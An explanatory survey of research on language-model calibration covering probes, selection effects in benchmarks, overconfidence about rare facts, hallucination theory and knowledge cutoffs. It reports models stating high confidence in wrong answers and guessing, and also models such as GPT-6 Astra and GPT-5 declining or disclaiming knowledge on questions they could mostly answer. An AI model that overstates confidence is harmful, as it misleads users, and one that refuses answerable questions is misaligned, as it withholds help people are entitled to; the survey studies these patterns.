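Adjusting a single number using the right data removed more than 80% of the calibration error for Llama and Mistral and about half of it for the other two models. When the number was set using the general dataset instead, two of the four models became worse calibrated than before, and a developer could not have told from that dataset which two.

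Jin and colleagues propose training the model itself to spread its probabilities more widely. When they trained on general questions and tested on the exams, this cut Llama's calibration error to 0.105 and Mistral's to 0.082, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. They also trained models on PopQA and tested them on TriviaQA, measuring confidence by agreement among samples. Their method lowered the average ECE from 0.085 for the original models to 0.067. The other training methods they tried all raised the average, and label smoothing raised it to 0.646.

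Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, fitted a more flexible correction that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They sampled two answers to each question, noted whether the two agreed, and fitted a rising curve from token probability to the chance of agreement. On new questions from the same dataset, this reduced average ECE on mathematics from 0.102 to 0.045. When they fitted the curve on one mathematics dataset and used it on the other, ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the raw probabilities.

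The correction still helped with other shifts. It reduced ECE from 0.135 to 0.081 between groups of languages. It also reduced ECE from 0.290 to 0.180 between sets of factual and science questions, although a curve fitted on the matching set reached 0.094. Zollo and colleagues did better with a second version, which first learns a score from the model's activations. Its ECE was 0.095 when they moved it between mathematics sets and 0.157 between question-answering sets.

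### Probes learn how hard their training questions were

Probes work very well on questions like those they were trained on, so they often look like the most promising measure of confidence. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes on seven datasets and tested each on all seven. The probes use only the question to predict how often the model will answer it correctly. Yang and colleagues estimated the true rate from 100 attempts per question, so a perfect probe would have a Brier score of 0. Some of the scores for Qwen3-8B are below, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

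| Probe trained on | TriviaQA (60%) | SimpleQA (3%) | GSM8K (94%) | MATH (83%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.116 | 0.059 | 0.241 | 0.127 |
| SimpleQA | 0.426 | 0.031 | 0.437 | 0.223 |
| GSM8K | 0.216 | 0.518 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| MATH | 0.324 | 0.857 | 0.041 | 0.047 |

GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones. Random confidences would score about 0.3 on any of these sets, so several of the probes did worse than random on datasets they weren't trained on. The model gets only about 3% of SimpleQA questions right, so the probe trained on MATH must have averaged over 80% confidence on them to score 0.857.

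A difference in subject can't be the whole explanation. TriviaQA and SimpleQA both consist of short factual questions, but the probe trained on SimpleQA did very badly on TriviaQA. The model gets almost every SimpleQA question wrong, so the probe predicted failure on TriviaQA questions, which the model usually gets right. The probes trained on GSM8K and MATH, where the model's accuracy is high, worked well on each other's datasets. The probes had evidently learned how often the model succeeds on their training set, along with whatever they learned about individual questions.

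Training on a mixture of easy and hard questions helps to some extent. A probe trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K scored 0.061 on SimpleQA, better than the 0.518 of the probe trained on GSM8K alone, and it stayed close to the best score on both of its training sets. On GPQA, however, it did worse than either single-dataset probe, so training on a mixture doesn't always help on a new task.

Calibration also worsened on new datasets in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), which trained predictors to estimate, before a model answers, how confident a probe would be afterwards. With 500 training examples, the predictors' average ECE across five open models was 0.19 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.27 on a different dataset from the same broad domain, such as factual recall or mathematics. When the predictors were tested on a different domain, the results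 were so inconsistent that Kale reports them as a negative result.

### Does the level or the ranking suffer more?

On new questions, a confidence measure can be too high or too low overall, which ECE mostly reflects, or it can fail to rank right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC reflects.

The largest failures are in the overall level of confidence. In Ni and colleagues' tests, the ECE of token probability and of the number trained with a calibration reward more than tripled. A good method can keep the level accurate, as their companion showed, but ranking got worse for every measure in their comparison. For the five measures in the table, AUROC's margin above chance (0.5) shrank by between 37% and 60%. Even the better-ranking version of the companion fell from an AUROC of 0.896 to 0.726.

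Ranking doesn't always get worse, though. Both of Finlay and colleagues' models had a higher AUROC on TriviaQA than on the mathematics they were trained on, although their ECE on TriviaQA was at least three times as large. AUROC also depends on the test questions. On a four-choice exam such as GPQA, a model that guesses at random is right about a quarter of the time, and no confidence measure can separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Some of the fall in ranking may therefore have little to do with unfamiliarity.

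The overall level of confidence is easier to correct, because a few hundred graded answers from the new domain are usually enough to adjust the model's percentages. This is harder in a conversation because users don't say when they move to a new domain, and the model uses one confidence scale for questions from many domains.

When a model's confidence is off by different amounts in different subjects, it can misrank answers across subjects. Suppose its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in mathematics but only 20% of the time on obscure facts. Even if it ranks answers well within each subject, a mathematics answer at 70% is much more likely to be right than an answer about an obscure fact at 80%. A rule that defends every answer above 75% would defend the answer about the obscure fact and abandon the mathematics answer.

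### Questions chosen because models fail them

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents an exam of expert-level questions in many subjects and reports calibration errors above 70% for all the leading models tested. These are some of the largest calibration errors ever reported. The best score on the full exam at the time was about 8%, so the models were giving wrong answers with great confidence.

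These errors partly result from how the exam was made. Its creators tried each proposed question on leading models and rejected the ones the models could answer. Such a filter can make even a perfectly calibrated model look very overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If you keep only the 200 questions it got wrong, its accuracy on them is zero and its overconfidence gap is 80 points.

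The effect is weaker for a model that wasn't used for the filtering, but it doesn't disappear, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose a different model fails 300 of the 1,000 questions, and the first model fails 150 of those 300. On a test made from the 300, the first model would be right half the time and overconfident by 30 points.

The filter doesn't fully explain the early models' overconfidence. If their confidence had separated right answers from wrong ones well, it would have been low on the questions they failed. It was high, so it separated them poorly, even if it matched accuracy on average across all the questions people had proposed. The size of the error also depends on accuracy, because average overconfidence can't exceed the share of wrong answers. Errors of 70 points date from when models got almost everything wrong. A model that gets three-quarters of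 the exam right can be overconfident by 25 points at most.

SimpleQA has the same problem, because OpenAI looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong when writing it. The very poor transfer results on SimpleQA therefore reflect this selection and the much harder questions, as well as the change of subject. TriviaQA is probably a fairer test of how calibration transfers from mathematics to ordinary factual questions.

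An experiment's design can also introduce selection. Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on subsets of questions chosen so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%. This keeps the measurements stable, but it removes right answers from any task that a model is good at. A model that is right 97% of the time and always reports 97% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it would have an ECE of 0.32 on a subset where 65% of its answers were right. GPT-5.4's ECE on mathematics, measured after it had answered, was also 0.32, which may reflect real overconfidence or only the selection.

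AUROC is safer here, because discarding some of the right answers at random doesn't change it on average.

| Domain | ECE, GPT-5.4 | AUROC, GPT-5.4 | ECE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

Both models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in mathematics than in factual recall. GPT-5.4's expected calibration error (ECE) was highest in the domain where its confidence separated them best.

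### When confidence holds up or falls too low

Calibration sometimes barely worsens on a new domain. After training on mathematics alone, Finlay and colleagues' 30B model had an ECE of 0.025 on GPQA's science questions, against 0.022 on mathematics. Its accuracy was 24 points lower on GPQA, but its stated confidence fell by about as much. The same model was badly overconfident on SimpleQA, so whatever it had learned about difficulty did not extend to obscure facts.

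Confidence can also end up too low. The probe that Yang and colleagues trained on SimpleQA was underconfident on nearly every easier dataset. For example, the open model gpt-oss-20b answers 96% of GSM8K problems correctly, but the probe predicted that it would fail, giving an error score of 0.853.

Underconfidence also occurs outside probes. Claude Opus 4.6, the best calibrated model on *Confidence Bench*, was underconfident on that benchmark. If an underconfident model in a dispute keeps only the answers above 90% confidence, it will give up many that it should have defended.

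## Are models overconfident about rare facts?

Language models answer questions about famous people and things more accurately than questions about obscure ones, as Kandpal and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) and Mallen and colleagues showed in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023). Models are more likely to get a fact right the more often it appears in text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains part of the reason. A fact's expected influence on a model during training is proportional to how often it appears, and updates from more common text can overwrite what the model learned from rarer text.

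A model is overconfident about rare facts only if its confidence falls more slowly than its accuracy as facts get rarer, so lower accuracy alone isn't a calibration failure. In most measurements, confidence does fall more slowly, though the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on how researchers measure confidence.

### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. The researchers took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song, or what city a basketball player was born in. The films were the best known and the players the least, judging by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. The figures below are averages over the six models.

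| Question | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed this film? | 53% | 87% |
| Who performed this song? | 31% | 84% |
| Where was this player born? | 13% | 76% |

Accuracy was 40 points lower on the questions about players than on those about films, but confidence was only 11 points lower. The two sets differ in more than their subjects' fame, since articles about a film nearly always name its director, while articles about a player seldom mention a birthplace. But within the film questions, a film's popularity correlated more strongly with accuracy than with confidence for five of the six models. For the sixth, ChatGPT, the two correlations were about the same.

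The confidence figures are probably too high, because Ni and colleagues averaged the probabilities of an answer's tokens. Once a model has written the first part of a name, the rest is often nearly certain. If a director's name has three tokens with probabilities of 40%, 95% and 100%, the average is 78%, but the model gives the whole name a probability of only 38%. The models were still overconfident, but much less so, when Ni and colleagues instead measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.150, and average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.317.

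How confidence is measured matters just as much on PopQA, the set of questions about mostly obscure people and works. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) there of 0.59 for stated confidence, 0.41 for the probability of the answer's tokens, and 0.08 for a trained predictor of whether the model knows the answer. For reasoning models, the error was 0.71 for stated confidence and still 0.08 for the predictor. The models evidently contain usable information about which obscure facts they have learned, but their stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

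*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) found that newer models' stated confidence barely changed with rarity. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended ten films, toys or local businesses to each user and stated their confidence. A recommendation counted as correct if the item existed in the catalogue. For Amazon toys, 52% of Mistral Large's recommendations existed when the user's next item was popular, and 28% when it was obscure. Claude's share fell from 50% to 40%. Average confidence hardly changed, so expected calibration error rose from 0.342 to 0.588 for Mistral and from 0.238 to 0.349 for Claude.

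The same models were underconfident about films. At least 97% of the films they recommended were in the catalogue, but their average confidence was between 78% and 86%. Ravikumar suspects that the prompt led the models to give a general rating of how good each recommendation was, not a probability that the item existed. If so, the result is better evidence of the number users would see than of what the models had learned.

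*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested models on diagnosing rare diseases. The expected calibration error (ECE) of a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the rarest. Its stated confidence still distinguished right from wrong answers very well on the rarest diseases, with an AUROC of 0.905. But the AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.79 to 0.36, below chance, so keeping the answers with the highest token probabilities would have favoured wrong ones.

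If a model gets few cases right, even good confidence ranking can't select a large share of its answers with high accuracy. If a model gets a share $p$ of all cases right, and a rule keeps a share $c$ of its answers with accuracy $\tau$, then $c\tau$ can't exceed $p$, so $c$ is at most $p/\tau$. The models got no more than 5% of the rarest cases right, so even a perfect confidence measure could keep at most 10% of their answers at 50% accuracy. The tenth of answers in which they were most confident was between 2% and 18% correct. For systems that retrieved information first, the most confident tenth was 74% to 83% correct.

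### Popular wrong answers

When models get a rare fact wrong, they often name something better known than the right answer. Ni and colleagues found this in 69% to 79% of the five open models' wrong birthplaces. ChatGPT kept naming the same well-known cities, so only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct. The tendency was much weaker for films and songs, where 44% to 64% of the open models' wrong answers were more popular than the right one. We would expect about half if popularity made no difference. ChatGPT's wrong film answers were usually obscure. The median director it named had pages in 5 language editions of Wikipedia, compared with 21 for the right one.

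Someone who has no idea where a player was born should guess a large city, because more players come from large cities, but shouldn't be confident in the guess. The evidence on confidence is also mixed. Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence was higher when the answer and the subject of the question appeared together in more Wikipedia articles, but there was almost no such relationship for birthplaces. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, which don't show that popularity causes overconfidence.

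Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested the effect of popularity more directly. They kept each multiple-choice question and its right answer fixed and changed the three wrong options. One version used randomly chosen wrong options, a "trap" version used options that were all more popular than the right answer, and a reverse version used options that were all less popular.

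In the trap version of one dataset, the right answer is always the least popular of four options. The 22 open models tested on it were about equally confident when they picked a very popular option (52% on average) and when they picked an unpopular one (53%). Only 3.5% of the very popular picks were right, compared with 46% of the unpopular ones, but that difference mostly follows from the dataset's design.

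Popular wrong options didn't make the open models less accurate on average. Across four datasets, accuracy was 42.5% with random wrong options, 43.8% in the trap version and 43.3% in the reverse version. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous but irrelevant name may be easier to rule out than a plausible obscure one. They also note that 29% of the models' errors in the trap version were on questions the same model got right in the reverse version. But since average accuracy was almost equal, the models must have got about as many questions right in the trap version and wrong in the reverse version. Results from the larger commercial models are better evidence that models favour popular options.

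| Model | Random wrong options | More popular wrong options | Less popular wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

### Recalibrating with popularity

Ni and colleagues also used popularity to correct overconfidence. They trained a small neural network to estimate whether an answer was right from the model's confidence, the popularity of the question's subject and of the answer, and the number of Wikipedia articles mentioning both. On held-out questions, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

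Popularity accounts for little of the drop in ECE, because the same kind of network trained on confidence alone did almost as well.

| Input to the correction | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw token probability) | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.839 |
| Confidence | 0.052 | 0.158 | 0.840 |
| Confidence and shared articles | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.877 |

The models were overconfident overall, and graded answers alone could correct this. Popularity data made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, counting the articles that mention both a film and its supposed director is quite close to looking the answer up. When the models estimated popularity themselves, the share of answers that the method correctly classed as right or wrong rose only from 77.1% to 79.0%, compared with 83.7% when the popularity figures came from Wikidata and Wikipedia.

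The correction also worked less well on a different kind of question. When Ni and colleagues trained it on one dataset and applied it to another, ECE rose from 0.137 using confidence alone to 0.147 when the count of shared articles was added. Discrimination still improved slightly, from 0.828 to 0.845. They revised the paper in August 2026, but the exact figures may not apply to current models because they tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT, along with Llama 3 and Qwen models from 2024.

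Abdallah and colleagues instead used popularity to change which option a model picks, by lowering the probabilities of popular options. This raised average accuracy by 32 points in the trap version, where penalising popularity is bound to help, and by 7 points in a fairer test with random wrong options.

### Why a calibrated model still gets rare facts wrong

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue mathematically that base models must make some errors about rare facts. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues later extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

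Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all of them correct.

| Times each person's birthday appears | People | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600,000 | 60 million |
| 2 | 10 million | 20 million |
| 1 | 20 million | 20 million |

Birthdays that appear exactly once account for 20 million of the 100 million statements, so the singleton rate is 20%. By an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, the chance that the next statement would be about someone new is also roughly 20%. The reason is that a statement picked at random can stand in for the next one, and its subject is missing from the other statements only if that person's birthday appeared once, which happens 20% of the time.

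Suppose people ask a model about birthdays in the same proportions. About 20% of their questions will be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. If it answers, it can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The singleton rate is therefore an estimate of how many facts are missing from the training text. It doesn't mean that models forget everything they have seen only once.

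Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the singleton rate, $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers, $N$ is the number of statements and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. In the example, $s = 0.2$, $E = 364$ and $N$ is 100 million, so the error rate is at least $0.18 - \delta$. They also describe a perfectly calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be at most about 0.201 here, so the bound can't be much improved.

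Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using very simple language models and large ones that learned facts from their prompts. They separately varied how many facts appeared only once and how miscalibrated the models were, and the results supported the theory. It doesn't cover every invented fact, though. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a published article usually appears in several places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Limited capacity or some other weakness must be responsible.

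The $\delta$ in the formula measures the mismatch between the model's output and its training text, rather than between its confidence and its accuracy. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large because the training text seldom contains that reply. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, so the bound mainly concerns base models. Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer, which increases $\delta$ but doesn't necessarily make the model overconfident in the answers it does give.

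The argument also doesn't imply that base models are overconfident about rare facts. A calibrated model asked for an unknown person's birthday gives each date a probability of about 0.27%. Any date it writes has that same chance of being right, so the model is calibrated even though its answer is almost always wrong. A user who sees only the date can't tell that it was a guess, but repeated sampling can reveal it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

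Getting rare facts wrong and being overconfident about them are different failures. More training text or a search tool can reduce the errors, but overconfidence needs another explanation, such as post-training that rewards guessing.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) suggests another explanation. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. A group of internal features, meaning patterns of activity with an identifiable role, leads the model to say it can't answer. These features are active by default, but other features that respond to familiar names suppress them.

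When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, its features for familiar names activate and switch off the default refusal, so it answers basketball. It declines to answer when asked about "Michael Batkin", an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the same features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. This is unusually strong evidence because they changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change.

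The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. It had apparently recognised his name and guessed. If this is common, the riskiest questions may be about moderately well-known people rather than people absent from a model's training data. However, the experiments covered only one model and measured whether it answered, not how confident it was.

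A confident error about a rare fact also seems harder for a model to correct from its own knowledge. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how highly models ranked the right answer's token when they were confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, where the facts are mostly common, fewer than 8.3% of the right answers fell outside the top 100 tokens. On PopQA, which has more rare facts, 35% did for Mistral-7B and 19% for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. When a user proposes the right answer, the model may already rank it close behind its own if the fact is common, but may have nothing to support it if the fact is rare.

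### What newer models do

Many tests of current models use questions like those in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) and measured the calibration of four OpenAI models. The models' stated confidence was consistently too high, although answers with higher confidence were more often right. The researchers also collected 100 answers to each question and found that agreement among them roughly matched accuracy for o1-preview, the best calibrated of the four.

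That result is striking because the questions had been selected for being difficult for earlier OpenAI models. It suggests that a model can be close to calibrated on obscure facts if its confidence is measured in the right way. The confidence that models state still seems less well calibrated. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used a version of the SimpleQA prompt in October 2026 and found that models from several families consistently stated high confidence in their wrong answers. They stated near-zero confidence when they said they didn't know, but this adds little to the answer itself.

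Models can also differ greatly in how much their stated confidence varies. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence for almost every answer, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. The questions required the models to find evidence, so this isn't a test of rare facts. SimpleQA's questions aren't sorted by popularity. These tests can show that models are overconfident on difficult factual questions, but not how quickly confidence falls as facts become rarer.

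Another widely reported figure is the "hallucination rate" from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis. It is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. "Guessing rate" would be a better name. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, reports these results for three models from 2025.

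| Model | Questions answered correctly | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% |

A guessing rate doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't take confidence into account. A model that answered every question and gave each guess 5% confidence would have a guessing rate of 100%, but it could be perfectly calibrated if 5% of those guesses were correct. A model with a guessing rate of 4% could still be overconfident, stating 99% confidence in every one of its wrong answers.

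A low guessing rate also does not mean that the answers a model does give are more reliable. By these figures, GPT-5 answered about 88% of questions, and 44% of those answers were right. Claude answered about 38%, and 42% of those answers were right. Claude gave far fewer wrong answers, but if a user had disputed one of its answers, it would have been about as likely to be right as GPT-5.

Kalai and colleagues propose a test that would connect guessing with calibration. The model is instructed to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" scores zero. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model's confidence $p$ implies an expected score of $p - 9(1-p)$ for answering, which is positive only when $p$ is above 90%. Repeating the test at several thresholds would show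 whether a model declines to answer more often as the threshold rises, and whether the answers it still gives are accurate enough to score above zero on average.

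## Do models know where their knowledge ends in time?

A model can lower its confidence on post-cutoff questions only if it can identify them. This requires a fairly accurate estimate of both its knowledge cutoff and today's date. Current models are unreliable on both. Some claim to know facts from periods they know almost nothing about, while others say they don't know facts that they usually get right.

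### A cutoff is a slope

A model's knowledge thins out gradually as events get closer to its cutoff date, partly because people keep writing about an event for years. Suppose an event produces 1,000 web pages in its first month and 100 in each later month. If a model's training data ends in June 2026, it could contain 3,400 pages about an event from June 2024, but at most 1,000 about an equally important event from June 2026. Events just before the cutoff are therefore rare facts in the training data, however famous they later become.

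New training data also contains a lot of old text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well open models predicted each version. They call the date of the best-predicted version the model's effective cutoff. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models' effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023, because new web crawls pick up many old copies and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. A model may therefore give an outdated answer even when its training data includes the newer information.

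Developers also train models in stages that use data from different periods. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, but Anthropic considers the model's knowledge reliable only up to February 2025.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured the slope in models released as recently as October 2026. They wrote 200 four-choice questions about financial facts that became public in each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They then fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a high level, a straight decline and a low level:

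$$\text{accuracy}(t) = a_{\text{low}} + (a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}) \times \frac{B - t}{B - S} \quad \text{for } S \le t \le B.$$

Here $S$ is the month when the decline starts and $B$ is the first month at the low level. For Claude Haiku 5.5, $S$ is October 2025 and $B$ is June 2026, so on facts from February 2026 the model has lost half of the advantage it has on older facts. Anthropic's stated cutoff for this model is June 2026, the same month as $B$.

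Questions about events from the period when a model's knowledge tapers off may be especially hard for it to judge, because it knows some of the answers but not others. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites work by Amayuelas and colleagues in which models failed to hedge about events near their cutoff.

### Stated, self-reported and measured dates

A model's cutoff can mean the date its developer states, the date the model gives when asked, or the date at which its accuracy drops in a test. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared all three for more than 30 models.

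The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and selected 1,713 by hand. They kept questions whose answers nobody could reliably have predicted, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They instructed each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one.

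To find the boundary, Pęzik and colleagues put the scores in date order and ran a changepoint algorithm, which looks for dates when the average score shifts abruptly. Algorithms of this kind typically choose the dates that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{segments}} \; \sum_{i \in \text{segment}} (s_i - \bar{s}_{\text{segment}})^2 + \beta K,$$

where $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score in its segment, $K$ is the number of changepoints and $\beta$ is a penalty for each one. The algorithm adds a changepoint only if splitting the scores there reduces the squared error by more than $\beta$. The last column below gives the share of questions after the last changepoint that each model declined to answer.

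| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | Measured drops | Refusals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
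| Gemma-3-4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

The cutoff dates that the models reported were often the least accurate, and none in this table is later than the developer's date. GPT-OSS-120B reported September 2021, two years before its measured boundary and almost three years before the date OpenAI states. A model can't look up when its training data ends, so it has to infer the date or repeat one it has seen. September 2021 was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, so GPT-OSS may be repeating earlier chatbots' statements about their own cutoffs.

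Measured dates have problems too. In Pęzik and colleagues' results, at least eleven models from nine developers have their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023. The researchers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's first drop, which came that month, may mark the end of an early training stage, but it seems unlikely that so many companies ended a training stage in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web text that the companies all use may have changed.

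Li and colleagues tested whether later questions were harder by giving the same questions to four older Qwen2.5 models, which couldn't have known any of the answers. From the first four months of the test period to the last four, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50 points, while the older models' fell by 4. Harder questions therefore explain very little of Astra's decline.

The stated dates of the newer models in their test were fairly accurate.

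| Model | Developer's date | Measured end of decline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 Apr 2026 | Jun 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 Feb 2026 | Jun 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Mar 2026 | Mar 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 |

The four-month difference for GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions, most of the end dates for Sol fell between March and June. Sol's decline began in November 2025, so OpenAI's date is near the middle of the decline, whereas Anthropic's date for Haiku 5.5 is at the end of that model's decline. Two developers can therefore give quite different dates for similar declines.

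### Refusing to answer after the boundary

Refusal rates in the news test ranged from 99% for GPT-4o to 13% for Gemma-3-4B. GPT-OSS-120B answered 68% of the questions after its boundary, and its average score on all of them, including those it refused, was 0.19 out of 2. If refusals scored zero, its answers averaged about 0.28, so most must have been wrong.

A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has misjudged its cutoff. Gemma-3-4B guessed on nearly every question, whatever the date. Even before its boundary, it refused only 0.4% of questions, though its average score was just 0.36. Grok-4 responded more clearly to the boundary, with its refusal rate rising from 6.5% to 77% as its score fell.

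Models can also decline to answer questions that they could answer correctly. Li and colleagues twice asked models the questions from January to September 2026, once requiring an answer and once allowing "I don't know".

| Model | Accuracy when required to answer | "I don't know" when allowed | Accuracy of the answers it then gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
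| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |

GPT-6 Astra almost never answered when it could decline, but the answers it did give were nearly always right. Based on these figures, it would have been right on about 52% of the questions it declined, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of these questions came from before its measured boundary, so it probably knew many of the answers. A test that allows refusals could therefore place a cautious model's boundary too early.

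This caution can be consistent with good calibration, since a model that is 52% confident may reasonably answer "I don't know", depending on how harmful a wrong answer would be. But the three OpenAI models clearly applied different standards to the same instruction, so "I don't know" doesn't mean the same thing from each of them.

### Claiming too little and too much

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' claims about what they know are accurate. Its benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions.

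For each fact, the model first had to choose the right value, usually from four options. It then chose again from a list that showed each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". For US inflation in June 2023, for example, it could choose 3.0% as a known value or as a guess.

They measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, excluding figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. The scoring gave no advantage to always answering that interest rates stayed the same. Random guessing would score about 27%.

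| Model | Accuracy | Claimed to know | Accuracy when claiming to know | Accuracy when not claiming to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |

The first three models claimed to know less than they did, and the last two claimed to know more. GPT-5's figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the 76% covers the 1,340 selected facts and the 38% covers all 2,226. Qian and colleagues' breakdown implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the selected facts, which reduces the gap from 38 points to about 31.

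GPT-5 accurately identified where its knowledge ended but understated its knowledge of earlier facts. Its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. After that quarter, it disclaimed knowledge of every fact. Before it, the model disclaimed knowledge of 46% of the facts but still got 75% of those right. The gap was largest for share prices, where it answered 59% of questions correctly but claimed to know only 5% of the answers. For example, it disclaimed knowledge of Intel's closing price for January 2021 but correctly guessed $55.51.

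The question format probably accounts for some of this underclaiming. Recognising a price among four options is easier than recalling it, so a model that can't recall the price could answer "I do not know" and still choose correctly. With only "I know" and "I do not know" available, a model also can't report that an answer is 75% likely to be right. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that asking for probabilities might give different results.

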